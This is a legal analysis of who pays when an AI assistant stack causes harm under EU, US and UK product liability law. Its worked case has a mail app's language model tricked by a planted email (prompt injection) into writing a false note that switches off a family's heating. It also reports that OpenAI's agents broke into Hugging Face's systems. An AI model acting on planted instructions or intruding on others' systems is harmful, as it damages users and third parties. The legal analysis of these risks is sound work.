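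Liability under the directive is strict, so the family does not have to show that anyone was careless. It must prove that a product was defective, that the family suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A company that tested its app thoroughly may still have to pay. The directive covers only damage suffered by people, not companies. But a home insurer that has paid for the burst pipes can take over the family's claim, and consumer groups can sue on behalf of many households where the law allows it.

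### Start date and national laws

The directive covers products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text used "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that day, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 removed the gap.

Older products stay under the old rules, and lawyers disputed whether those rules covered software (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). An update can bring an old app under the new rules if it changes the app so much that the law treats the result as a new product. An update that makes a heating app start reading the shared store could well count as such a change, as it could under the Cyber Resilience Act.

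EU states have to write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that only three had finished.

| Progress in late summer 2026 | States |
|---|---|
| Finished | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
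| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since finished, with parliament passing the law on 8 October and the official gazette publishing it on 27 October. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adopting theirs. Austria's justice ministry produced a draft, but according to Januschewsky no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December.

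The delay matters because a directive cannot by itself impose liability on a private company. A family in a state that has not yet adopted the directive into its law would have to sue under the old national law, which the state's courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as possible. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), lawyers at Reed Smith, expect the late states mostly to copy the directive's text. States generally may not make their rules stricter or more lenient than the directive, although it leaves them some choices.

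### Software, components and control

The directive's preamble lists apps and AI systems as examples of software, and it treats software on a device the same as software in the cloud. The makers of two mail apps with identical code, one running on a phone and the other on a remote server, therefore face the same liability. The maker of the second may still have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. A general-purpose AI model that app makers use over the internet is very probably software too.

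The directive does not cover free open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, so the family in the worked case could not claim from a volunteer who published a mail-filing extension. A company that builds the volunteer's code into its own product is liable for defects in it. Software supplied in exchange for personal data usually counts as commercial.

Information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmful health advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The mail app's maker might argue that the false note is also information, but the family would be suing over the app that wrote it, and the app is software, which the new directive treats as a product. The argument would be stronger if the family had themselves followed bad advice from the assistant about winter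 heating.

Whether one company answers for another's software depends on three definitions.

| Term | Meaning in the directive | Example from the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Any item, physical or not, that is part of a product or connected to it, including a related service | The language model that the mail app uses |
| Related service | A connected digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions | The shared store, for a heating app that follows the family's plans |
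| Manufacturer's control | The manufacturer connects or supplies the component itself, or authorises or consents to someone else doing so. Control also includes the ability to supply updates | The heating company's decision to connect its app to the store |

A manufacturer is liable for its own defects and for damage caused by a defective component connected to its product under its control. The makers of both apps chose the model, so they are liable for defects in it. The heating company is also liable for defects in the store. The mail app is different because the heating company did not choose it and may never have heard of it, and the heating app reads whatever is in the store.

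### When a connected product is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large may expect or that the law requires, regardless of how well this family understood its assistant. The test concerns safety, not quality, so a mail app is not defective merely because it puts letters in the wrong folder.

Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists nine kinds. The one that most helps the family is the foreseeable effect on a product of other products that people are likely to use with it. The preamble's example is a smart home. When a heating app reads a store that a dozen other apps can write to, its maker should expect some of the notes to be wrong. If one unconfirmed sentence can turn off the heat during a frost, the app probably lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. This holds whether the sentence came from a hostile email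 or from the misread date in variant (a).

This factor helps less against the mail app, because it covers other products' effects on a product, not that product's effects on others. The mail app's maker could argue that misreading a date makes its app unreliable, and that only the connection to a boiler made it dangerous. The family could reply that this use was foreseeable, because the app exists to save facts that other apps will use. The claim over the overwritten records is easier to make. The directive counts destroyed data as damage, so it would be hard to call an app safe if a stranger's email could make it destroy a family's records.

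Courts must also consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements, and a vulnerability alone can make a product defective. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will set many of these requirements, and the family may then be able to use a breach of it as evidence of a defect.

A claim against the language model's provider would be harder. The provider would argue that no model can resist every planted text, so nobody is entitled to expect one to. The family might point out that some models resist such attacks far better than others, but a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. As the maker of a component, the provider also escapes liability if it can prove that the defect came from the design of the finished product. It would argue that the mail app's maker chose to let a stranger's email write to the store unchecked. That defence looks fairly strong for the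 pipes, but it would be weaker if the provider had advertised its model as safe for reading strangers' mail.

A warning does not make a defective product safe, so a warning in the manual would not protect the heating company from liability either. Courts must also allow for foreseeable carelessness by users, such as clicking through a permission request. This weakens Anthropic's defence of the calendar flaw, which relied on the user having given permission. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has done so. If the heating app had a frost-protection setting, its failure to prevent frost damage would therefore count against it.

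The platform is responsible for its own software as the manufacturer of the assistant and the store, which it designed for apps that read and write one another's records. The family could argue that a store is defective if it passes on a stranger's claim without showing where it came from. The platform would reply that no law clearly requires such labels and that the heating app could have checked. The family's argument is reasonable but untested, and it does not depend on whether the apps count as the platform's components.

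### The companies the family can sue

The family can sue the manufacturer of any defective product, and a company that puts its name on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer. It can also sue the maker of a defective component if the component made the finished product defective and the finished product's manufacturer controlled the connection between them. Without such control, the family can still sue the component's maker if the component is itself a product. The mail app is software and therefore a product, so the family can sue its maker with or without that control.

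If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the family can sue a company that did at least two of storing, packing, addressing and sending the product. That last rule was written for parcels and will rarely matter for apps.

Distributors are liable only as a fallback. If the family cannot identify a liable company in the EU, it can ask the distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does neither within a month becomes liable. Denmark plans to keep a separate rule under which a distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous, although Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

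The same one-month rule applies to online platforms through which consumers buy from traders, but only if the platform presents the product, or handles the sale, in a way that would make an average consumer think that the platform or someone under its control provides the product. An app page that clearly names an independent maker would probably not give that impression, but an assistant's message such as "I've filed your mail" might if it doesn't mention any other company.

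Even then, the platform can avoid this kind of liability by giving the family the name of a liable company in the EU. This helps the family if the maker is hard to find, as the makers of short-lived connector servers may be, but not if the maker is easy to find and has no money. States may set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent or vanished companies, but do not have to.

### Defects that appear after sale

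Under both directives, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This defence fits apps less well than products such as kettles, because an app's maker can change it every week after release.

The new directive removes this defence when the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as a related service, software, or a missing update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, by itself or through someone else. The mail app's maker therefore cannot argue that its app was safe at launch and became easy to fool only when the model provider replaced the model. The maker chose the model, so it is also responsible for the replacement.

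A company that leaves a known weakness unrepaired or stops providing updates can be liable for the resulting damage, although the directive does not itself require updates. It is not liable on this ground if it supplied the necessary update and the owner did not install it.

Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small company cannot use the defence by claiming it had never heard of prompt injection. A maker might still try the defence if the attack was of an entirely new kind. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it entirely.

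The family has three years to sue from when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Its right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but a routine update does not.

### When several companies are liable

Several companies may be liable for the frozen pipes. If so, their liability is joint and several, which means the family can claim all 18,000 euros from any one of them without working out each company's share. It would sensibly choose a company that is easy to sue and able to pay.

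The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law. Suppose the heating company pays the full amount, and a court later sets the shares at 50% for the heating company, 30% for the mail app's maker and 20% for the platform. The heating company can recover 3,600 euros from the platform and 5,400 from the mail app's maker. If that maker has vanished, the remaining companies bear the 5,400-euro loss, not the family. Recourse also lets the heating company claim from the mail app's maker even though they have no contract.

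A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree with that company to waive recourse, meaning it will not seek repayment from the company for a defect. The small company must have had fewer than 50 staff, and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than 10 million euros, when it put the software on the market. Victims can still sue the small company directly. A platform could offer this waiver to small app makers if it were the manufacturer that integrated their apps, but platform terms often require the maker to indemnify the platform instead. A waiver from the platform would not stop the heating company from seeking recourse against the mail app's maker.

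A defendant cannot reduce what it owes the family by showing that an outsider contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. If the heating app was defective, the heating company owes the full amount even though a stranger sent the email. This matters a great deal when nobody can trace the stranger.

The family's own fault can reduce its compensation. The preamble mentions negligent failure to install an update that would have prevented the damage. Companies will probably argue that the same applies to people who let an assistant act without asking for confirmation. A court might accept that argument from a company that had required confirmation by default and clearly explained what turning it off would do. The argument would be much weaker from a company that had turned confirmation off by default.

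Companies also cannot use their terms to limit or exclude liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap that liability. The companies can still divide the final cost among themselves.

### Is a permitted app the platform's component?

A platform can host a defective app even if its own software is sound. In variant (a), for example, a court might find nothing wrong with the store and hold only that the mail app misread the date. If the mail app is a component within the platform's control, the platform is liable for the damage caused by that bug. Otherwise, the family has to claim against the mail app's maker or persuade the court that the heating app was defective too.

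The mail app easily qualifies as a component, because the definition includes anything connected to a product and the app connects to the assistant and its store. Control is a harder question. The platform has control if it "authorises or consents to" the connection, and a platform that reviews an app and grants it access has authorised the connection in the ordinary sense of the word.

According to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection "merely by providing for the technical possibility" of it, by recommending certain brands, or by not prohibiting a component. But presenting another company's component as part of one's own product can amount to consent. The preamble gives the example of a smart television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from another company's website. The television's maker is liable for defects in that app, alongside the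 app's maker.

The answer therefore probably depends on what the platform does, as in these five arrangements.

| What the platform does | Closest wording | Is the app probably within its control? |
|---|---|---|
| Supports an open protocol, so that users can connect any server they like | Technical possibility; not prohibiting | No |
| Lists apps under their makers' names after a basic automatic check | Recommending; not prohibiting | Probably not |
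| Reviews each app, sets conditions, grants access and can withdraw it | Authorising the connection | Unclear |
| Advertises mail filing as a feature of the assistant and uses another company's app for it | Presenting the component as part of the product | Yes |
| Lets the assistant choose an app and connect to it without the user's involvement | Making the connection itself | Probably |

The third arrangement is how many app stores work, and there are good arguments on both sides. The platform can argue that allowing an app into its store is not consent to the app becoming part of the platform's own product. If it were, every phone maker with an app store would be liable for every defective app on its phones, and EU lawmakers would surely have said so. Instead, they made an online platform liable only when it appears to be behind the product and cannot name a liable company. That limited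 rule would seem almost pointless if approving an app already made the platform liable for it.

The family can answer that the limited rule would still cover many cases, such as a marketplace that sells other companies' toasters without connecting them to a product of its own. A household assistant, by contrast, gives the mail app access to its store and passes the app's notes to other products. The word "merely" also means that the preamble does not rule out liability for a platform that does more than make a connection possible. The preamble only helps courts to interpret the articles, so it cannot remove the word "authorises" from the definition.

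Individual approval, control over permissions and the power to cut the app off look more like authorisation than technical possibility, so the family's reading of the wording is better. Judges may still be reluctant to adopt it because of the consequences for ordinary app stores. A court could instead treat an app as a component only for the functions in which the assistant uses it. The mail app would then be a component when it writes to the assistant's data store, but a game in the same app store would not. This rule would cover many Alexa+ apps, because Amazon's AI chooses when to call them.

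Platforms might respond to the family's reading by reviewing fewer apps, so that they could say they had authorised none of them. That would be risky, because if an assistant let unchecked apps write to the data store a family's heating relies on, the assistant itself would be easier to call defective. The foreseeable effect of those apps is one of the factors a court must consider. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will make clear what the new rules mean for everyday software.

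### Which losses count

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data. Januschewsky notes that a 500-euro deductible for property damage no longer applies. The table applies these rules to the worked case and its variants.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes, soaked walls and furniture | Yes | Damage to private property, including property that the family also uses for work |
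| The downstairs neighbour's ceiling | Yes | The injured person does not need a contract with anyone |
| The family's overwritten records | Yes | The material loss, such as the cost of restoring them |
| Records that a parent also uses for freelance work | No | The preamble excludes data with any professional use |
| The business's 40,000 euro payment | No | The victim is a company and the loss is purely financial |
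| The job applicant's lost chance | No | Discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves |

The directive does not cover damage to the defective product itself. If one company sold the boiler with the app as a component, the family could not claim under the directive for damage to the boiler, but it could claim for the floor. If the family added another company's controller to an existing boiler, the boiler would count as other property.

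The right to compensation for lost or corrupted data may be of limited value. If the platform can restore the records from a backup at no cost to the family, there may be no material loss. If the records were irreplaceable, such as years of notes about a child, there is no restoration cost or market price on which to base compensation. Any compensation for distress would depend on national law. The directive does not cover leaks, so data protection law would apply instead to a theft like the one involving Drift.

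In variant (b), the loss would fall outside the directive even if the victim were a person rather than a business. If a payment app sent a family's 40,000 euros to a fraudster because of a false note, the loss would still be purely financial. The family could recover 18,000 euros under the directive for a flooded house, but nothing for its emptied savings account. Neither the business in variant (b) nor the applicant in variant (c) benefits from the directive's strict liability. The business can still rely on its contracts and on national law, and the applicant may have claims under national law or data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

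### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the new debate

In September 2022, alongside the new product rules, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people to bring fault-based claims under national law. Such claims can cover more kinds of loss than the product rules do. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, it would have created a presumption of a causal link, which the defendant could rebut. Courts could also have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage.

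The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive. Parliament's consumer protection committee agreed by 32 votes to 15 that such a law was premature, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI liability directive* reports that Voss, a German from the centre-right, and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, opposed the withdrawal and jointly asked the Commission for an updated version. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. In December, Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to take the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

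The argument returned on 22 October 2026, when the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen split over AI liability in a plenary debate. Socialists and Greens wanted new rules, which the centre-right's Arba Kokalari opposed. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and that AI companies should be liable like other manufacturers.

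Her comparison with a phone charger is a weak argument for a new law, because the directive already treats commercial software the same way. If an AI product causes a fire, its maker is liable even if it was not at fault. The comparison fails for a false payment or an unfair rejection, because chargers don't cause that sort of harm.

Benifei argues in Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still have trouble proving fault and causation, especially when a system acts autonomously. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a July 2025 study for the Parliament found that neither the product directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. The study called for separate strict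 liability for such systems. That could help the rejected applicant if it covered her kind of loss, but it would not help the business in variant (b) unless paying invoices became a high-risk use.

Kokalari answered that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and is falling behind American and Chinese competitors. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, repeatedly called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents at a summit the week before. But the Act's rules on providers and deployers do not give victims a right to compensation, so citing them does not answer Benifei.

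Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, gave Parliament a more practical reason. He said national governments had been very reluctant and nobody expected an agreement soon. He also pointed to the new product directive. There is a reasonable case for waiting to see how courts apply the directive before adding another law, since they could settle points such as the meaning of control. But waiting will not help the business or the applicant, because the directive explicitly limits who can claim and for what.

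Waiting also leaves a gap for AI that has not reached the market. A manufacturer is not liable under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company whose experimental agent breaks into someone else's systems during a test could rely on that defence. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

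## Component suppliers and platforms in American and British law

The EU directive sets one rule for all member states. In the United States, each state has its own liability law, much of which judges have made case by case. Britain's 1987 statute follows the European directive that the EU has just replaced.

American law on bought-in parts owes much to *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). In the nineteenth century, according to Lawfare, most people could sue over a dangerous product only if they had a contract with the seller. New York's highest court dropped that limit in *MacPherson*, after the wooden spokes of a car wheel crumbled under a driver. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held that Buick should have inspected it. The maker of a finished product is therefore responsible for the parts it chooses. The component parts doctrine applies when the injured person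 instead sues the company that made the part.

### When the maker of a part is liable

Many courts follow the version in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law by a body of judges, lawyers and academics. The supplier of a component is liable in two situations:

1. The component was defective in itself, and the defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design of the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

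A company that sells a sound valve is not responsible for a badly designed machine containing it unless the company substantially participated in integrating the valve into the machine's design. Making the company study every machine its customers build would be wasteful. Giving technical advice or making a part to the customer's specifications does not by itself count as substantial participation.

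Courts are even more lenient with suppliers of raw materials. DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke apart in patients' bodies. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had told Vitek that it did not make Teflon for medical use. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. Suppliers had meanwhile become reluctant to sell materials for implants, and in 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most of them. Schnurr fears that suppliers will become similarly reluctant to supply high-risk AI, and the implant market offers some precedent.

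A language model is more like the valve than like Teflon. Sand and plastic have hardly any design to criticise, whereas a model provider trains its model to behave in certain ways, keeps changing it, and usually runs it on its own servers. On that comparison, the family would have to show that the model itself was defective. In many states, that means proving that the provider could have used a safer design at reasonable cost. The large differences between models in the prompt injection contest would be useful evidence, but the family would still have to show that a safer model would have ignored this email.

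### Model makers, fine-tuners and integrators

Botero Arcila (2025), in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*, applies the rules on components and raw materials to AI. She divides the work into programming, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and implementation, and names several factors for a court to weigh:

- the relative expertise of the companies;
- the stage at which safety measures are most efficient;
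- the context in which someone deploys the system;
- whether the supplier of a component should foresee particular uses and risks;
- how far each company took part in the outcome that caused the harm.

These factors closely resemble the grounds of knowledge, cost and control discussed earlier, and a court would have to decide how much weight to give each.

For the frozen pipes, the factors of context and foresight favour the model provider, because it may not have known about the boiler. Expertise and perhaps efficiency count against it, since one improvement to the model would help every app built on it. If the provider's engineers had helped the heating company design an app that acts on stored notes, the provider's defence would be much weaker under both these factors and the *Restatement*.

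If the mail app's maker had instead made the model easier to fool by fine-tuning it badly, the EU's AI Act would probably not treat the maker as a model provider. An American court using Botero Arcila's factors could still hold the maker responsible for that weakness.

Integrators are the least able to shift blame to others. The heating company knew what a false note could do and chose to let a single note turn off the heat. It could seek recourse from the supplier of a faulty part, but the model and the shared store may both have worked as designed.

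One court has already let a claim of this type against a model supplier go forward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot and Google after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Sayidali treats Google's possible liability as a component manufacturer as one of the case's three main questions. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the component-manufacturer claim against Google, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She decided only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google had done.

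The component parts doctrine doesn't easily fit the link between the two apps, because the mail app is not part of the heating app and nobody integrated one into the other's design. *Product Liability Law and AI* (2024) argues more generally that product liability law assumes physical objects moving along an orderly chain of suppliers, which AI systems may not have. The mail app's maker would have to defend its app as a product in its own right.

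The family could also use a 2019 Supreme Court case, *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, against the heating company. Sailors had fallen ill from asbestos that other companies supplied for use with the defendants' ship equipment. The court held that a manufacturer must warn users if its product requires another company's part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to think users will realise this. The heating app requires the platform's store to follow the family's plans, and few families would guess that a stranger's email could affect the boiler. But the decision covers only maritime law, the heating app doesn't strictly require the mail app, and the duty is only to warn.

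### Whether an app is a product

All of this assumes that software is a product. American product liability law developed around tangible goods, and courts disagree about how far it extends beyond them. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that a tool New Jersey judges used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants was not a product under that state's law. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that the chatbot was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. According to Hilbert, most courts have taken a middle course, examining a digital service feature by feature.

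Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University, who found that one state had classed a gambling app as a product and another had not. She adds that AI products "behave", whereas the usual test for a defect was designed for things whose condition is fixed. A mail app, for example, may file a thousand emails correctly and then follow instructions in the next one.

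The heating company would have trouble denying that its app is a product if it sells the app with a boiler controller. The platform and the maker of the mail app could argue that they provide services. If they succeeded, the family would have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. That may not be hard to prove against the maker of the mail app, because security agencies have widely publicised prompt injection. It is harder to prove against a platform that kept the store running as promised and broke no clear rule.

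Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that courts should look for a single answer. They think negligence, product liability and other rules will each suit different uses of AI and harms. This is persuasive for cases as different as a chatbot's medical advice and a robot's faulty brake. In a stack, however, the family might have to win against the heating company under one rule and against the platform under another, over the same night's damage.

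### Losses that are only money

The business in variant (b) faces a different obstacle, the economic loss rule. American courts generally don't let someone recover purely financial loss through negligence or product liability when nobody is hurt and no other property is damaged. They usually reason that companies can deal with such losses by contract, and that one mistake could otherwise make a company liable to an unlimited number of people.

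Liability for stolen data can depend on state law and on the relationship between the parties. After hackers stole details of about 2.4 million payment cards from the grocery chain Schnuck Markets, banks sued for the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraud. In 2018 a federal appeals court rejected the claim under Illinois and Missouri law. The banks had no direct contract with Schnuck, but both sides had joined the card networks, whose rules already dealt with such losses. In the same year, Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of the hospital group UPMC to sue after thieves used their data to file false tax returns. UPMC had required its staff to provide the data and had a duty to protect it that did not come from a contract.

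The business looks more like the banks because it accepted the terms of the platform and both app makers and could, at least in theory, have bargained for protection. A court would probably hold it to those terms, which often cap liability at a small sum.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes extending negligence to financial and emotional injury when a general model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A model that forged an invoice would qualify. In variant (b), however, an outsider committed the fraud and deceived the model, so even this reform might not help.

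The family's burst pipes are property damage, which the rule doesn't bar. The overwritten records are less certain, because courts disagree about whether data counts as property for this purpose. The rejected applicant has lost an opportunity, so her best hope is anti-discrimination law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in 2024 allowed a claim that a supplier of screening software had acted as the agent of the employers using it. *Law at the Speed of AI* correctly presents this as permission for the claim to proceed, while Hilbert describes it as a finding of liability. The decision would help the applicant bring a claim against the maker of the ranking tool if she had lost her place because of her age or race, but a rival's lie about her withdrawal is not discrimination by itself.

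### The stranger who sent the email

When a criminal corrupts the data, each company in the stack is likely to blame the criminal. American courts sometimes accept that a later crime breaks the causal link between a company's carelessness and the harm. This defence usually fails if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on a shared entrance broken cannot easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

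An app that reads strangers' email for a family has a similar problem, since hostile email is the obvious danger. In the UPMC case, Pennsylvania's court also rejected the argument that the thieves' crime ended the hospital group's duty. The model provider is further from the harm. The heating company's carelessness, if any, lay in trusting an unconfirmed note, whoever caused the error, though the company could say that it had never thought about email. In variant (a) there is no criminal to blame.

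*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that an AI agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the defendant. A defendant need only foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, and published incidents have now made unauthorised and irreversible actions by agents a known danger. This argument seems right for companies that build agents, but it is less clear that it applies to a small heating company that only reads from a data store.

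California is testing in court what a model developer owes to third parties. On 16 November 2026 the state sued the OpenAI Foundation after several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including the Hugging Face incident. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The state has yet to prove this. The allegations concern OpenAI's own testing, so the case may have little bearing on a model that someone else built into an app. It could still influence what courts regard as reasonable care by a model provider, which would matter to any family suing for negligence.

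### Platform immunity and marketplaces

A platform has two further defences in America. The first is Section 230, part of a 1996 law, under which an online service is not treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. The platform in the worked case would argue that it only stored and passed on another company's note.

Recent rulings have narrowed this protection. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California judge distinguished publishing decisions from design decisions and let claims about features such as beauty filters and weak age checks continue. Hilbert reports that the jury awarded compensatory and punitive damages and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". A federal appeals court went further in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that a feed selected by TikTok's algorithm was TikTok's own expression. Other appeals courts disagree, and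 the Supreme Court has not settled the matter.

The family should therefore challenge the store's design, specifically the missing source label and the assistant's choice of when to call the app. The maker of the mail app has an even weaker claim to immunity, because its own software wrote the note.

The second defence is that a marketplace is not a seller. Elvy, in *E-Commerce Platforms as Product Merchants and Sellers*, notes that several courts have hesitated to hold marketplaces liable for goods sold by others. In *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019), a headlamp bought on Amazon set fire to a house, and the home insurer sued. The appeals court refused to give Amazon Section 230 immunity but still ruled in its favour, because under Maryland law the seller was the outside firm that had owned the lamp. A California court reached the opposite result a year later, in *Bolger v. Amazon*, over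 a laptop battery that exploded. Amazon had stored the battery, taken the payment and shipped the product, and the court thought it was well placed to press for safer goods.

Elvy argues that platforms meeting certain criteria should count as sellers. An assistant that chooses an app and runs it for the family does more than Amazon did with the battery, so the reasoning in *Bolger* should apply at least as strongly. But many apps are free, and a court might hesitate to call a platform the seller of a free app. Even if the argument succeeded, the platform would be liable only for defects in the mail app, and the family would still have to prove a defect.

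### Federal and state bills

Legislators have settled few of these disputes. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, American attempts to pass general laws on software developers' liability have mostly faltered. The United States still had no unifying federal law on AI liability when Hilbert's article appeared at the end of October 2026.

Two bills introduced in the Senate in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would class AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. It would settle the first question in the family's case. The RISE Act, from Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain information about those systems.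 It would not apply to a household assistant. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends on 3 January 2027.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or that others share the fault, so the law does not settle which of the four companies is responsible. A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have gone much further, making developers of powerful models strictly liable for some injuries to people who had not used the models, such as the downstairs neighbour. It did not pass that year.

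Mozilla (2025), which makes the Firefox browser, published research favouring a middle position in which companies along the AI value chain would share liability if the victim could show fault. Courts would ease the burden of proof and give victims better access to evidence, and stricter rules would apply in some cases. Easier proof could help the family more than a new definition of "product", since they can't see what happened inside any of the four companies.

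### Britain's 1987 Act and the plans to replace it

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, including components and raw materials. But Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon* reports that the Law Commission, which recommends law reforms for England and Wales, doubts that the Act covers software. The family could probably sue over a boiler controller with a faulty built-in program, but a downloaded mail app might fall outside the Act.

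On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on reform, which runs until 14 January 2027. The table compares the main proposals, as listed on its *Product liability* page, with the present law.

| Subject | 1987 Act | Proposal | Effect in the worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | Doubtful unless it comes inside a physical product | Both are products, however the supplier delivers them | Both apps, the assistant and the model would count |
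| Platforms | Liable as producers, or as suppliers that fail to name their source | Marketplaces join the list of parties that may be liable, and platforms' design features count as products | The family could challenge the design of the shared store |
| Lost data | No clear right to compensation | Compensation for destroyed and corrupted data | The overwritten records would count |
| Mixed-use property | Covered only if the owner uses it mainly in private | Covered | A parent's soaked work laptop would count |
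| Component makers | Not liable if the finished product's design, or its maker's instructions, wholly caused the defect | Existing defences stay, with updates for digital products | The model provider could still blame the apps' design |

The proposal's boldest step is to expressly name the design components and features of online platforms, so the family could challenge the missing source label without first arguing that the store is a product. It doesn't settle whether the platform is also liable for the mail app. Adding marketplaces to the list could make it liable, unless marketplaces can avoid liability by naming the app's maker, as in the EU.

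The Commission also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, with a "risk-sharing mechanism", for cases of exceptional evidential difficulty. A court could presume that a product was defective unless the company showed otherwise. The family has a reasonable case for such help, because four companies hold the records and the sender has vanished. But difficulties of proof are ordinary in a stack of AI products, so a company might argue that the family's difficulties aren't "exceptional".

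The component maker's defence suits cases where one company clearly designed the finished product. If the mail app, the store and the heating app each contributed, the model provider may struggle to show that another company's design was *wholly* to blame. Read literally, the defence's present wording is therefore better for the family than the American doctrine, under which a supplier of a sound part is not liable by default.

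Claims outside the 1987 Act rest largely on negligence and contract. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* describes a draft statement by legal experts, who accept that the chain of contracts will matter most in many commercial cases. That chain may leave the loss with the weakest party. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. The committee wants responsibility to fall on those best able to prevent harm.

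APIL, an association of lawyers who represent injured people, raised a different worry about the taskforce's draft. If a court treated an AI system's output as a new intervening act, the output could break the chain of causation and free both the model developer and the app developer from liability. California's AB 316 deals with much of this problem in a single rule that British lawmakers could copy.

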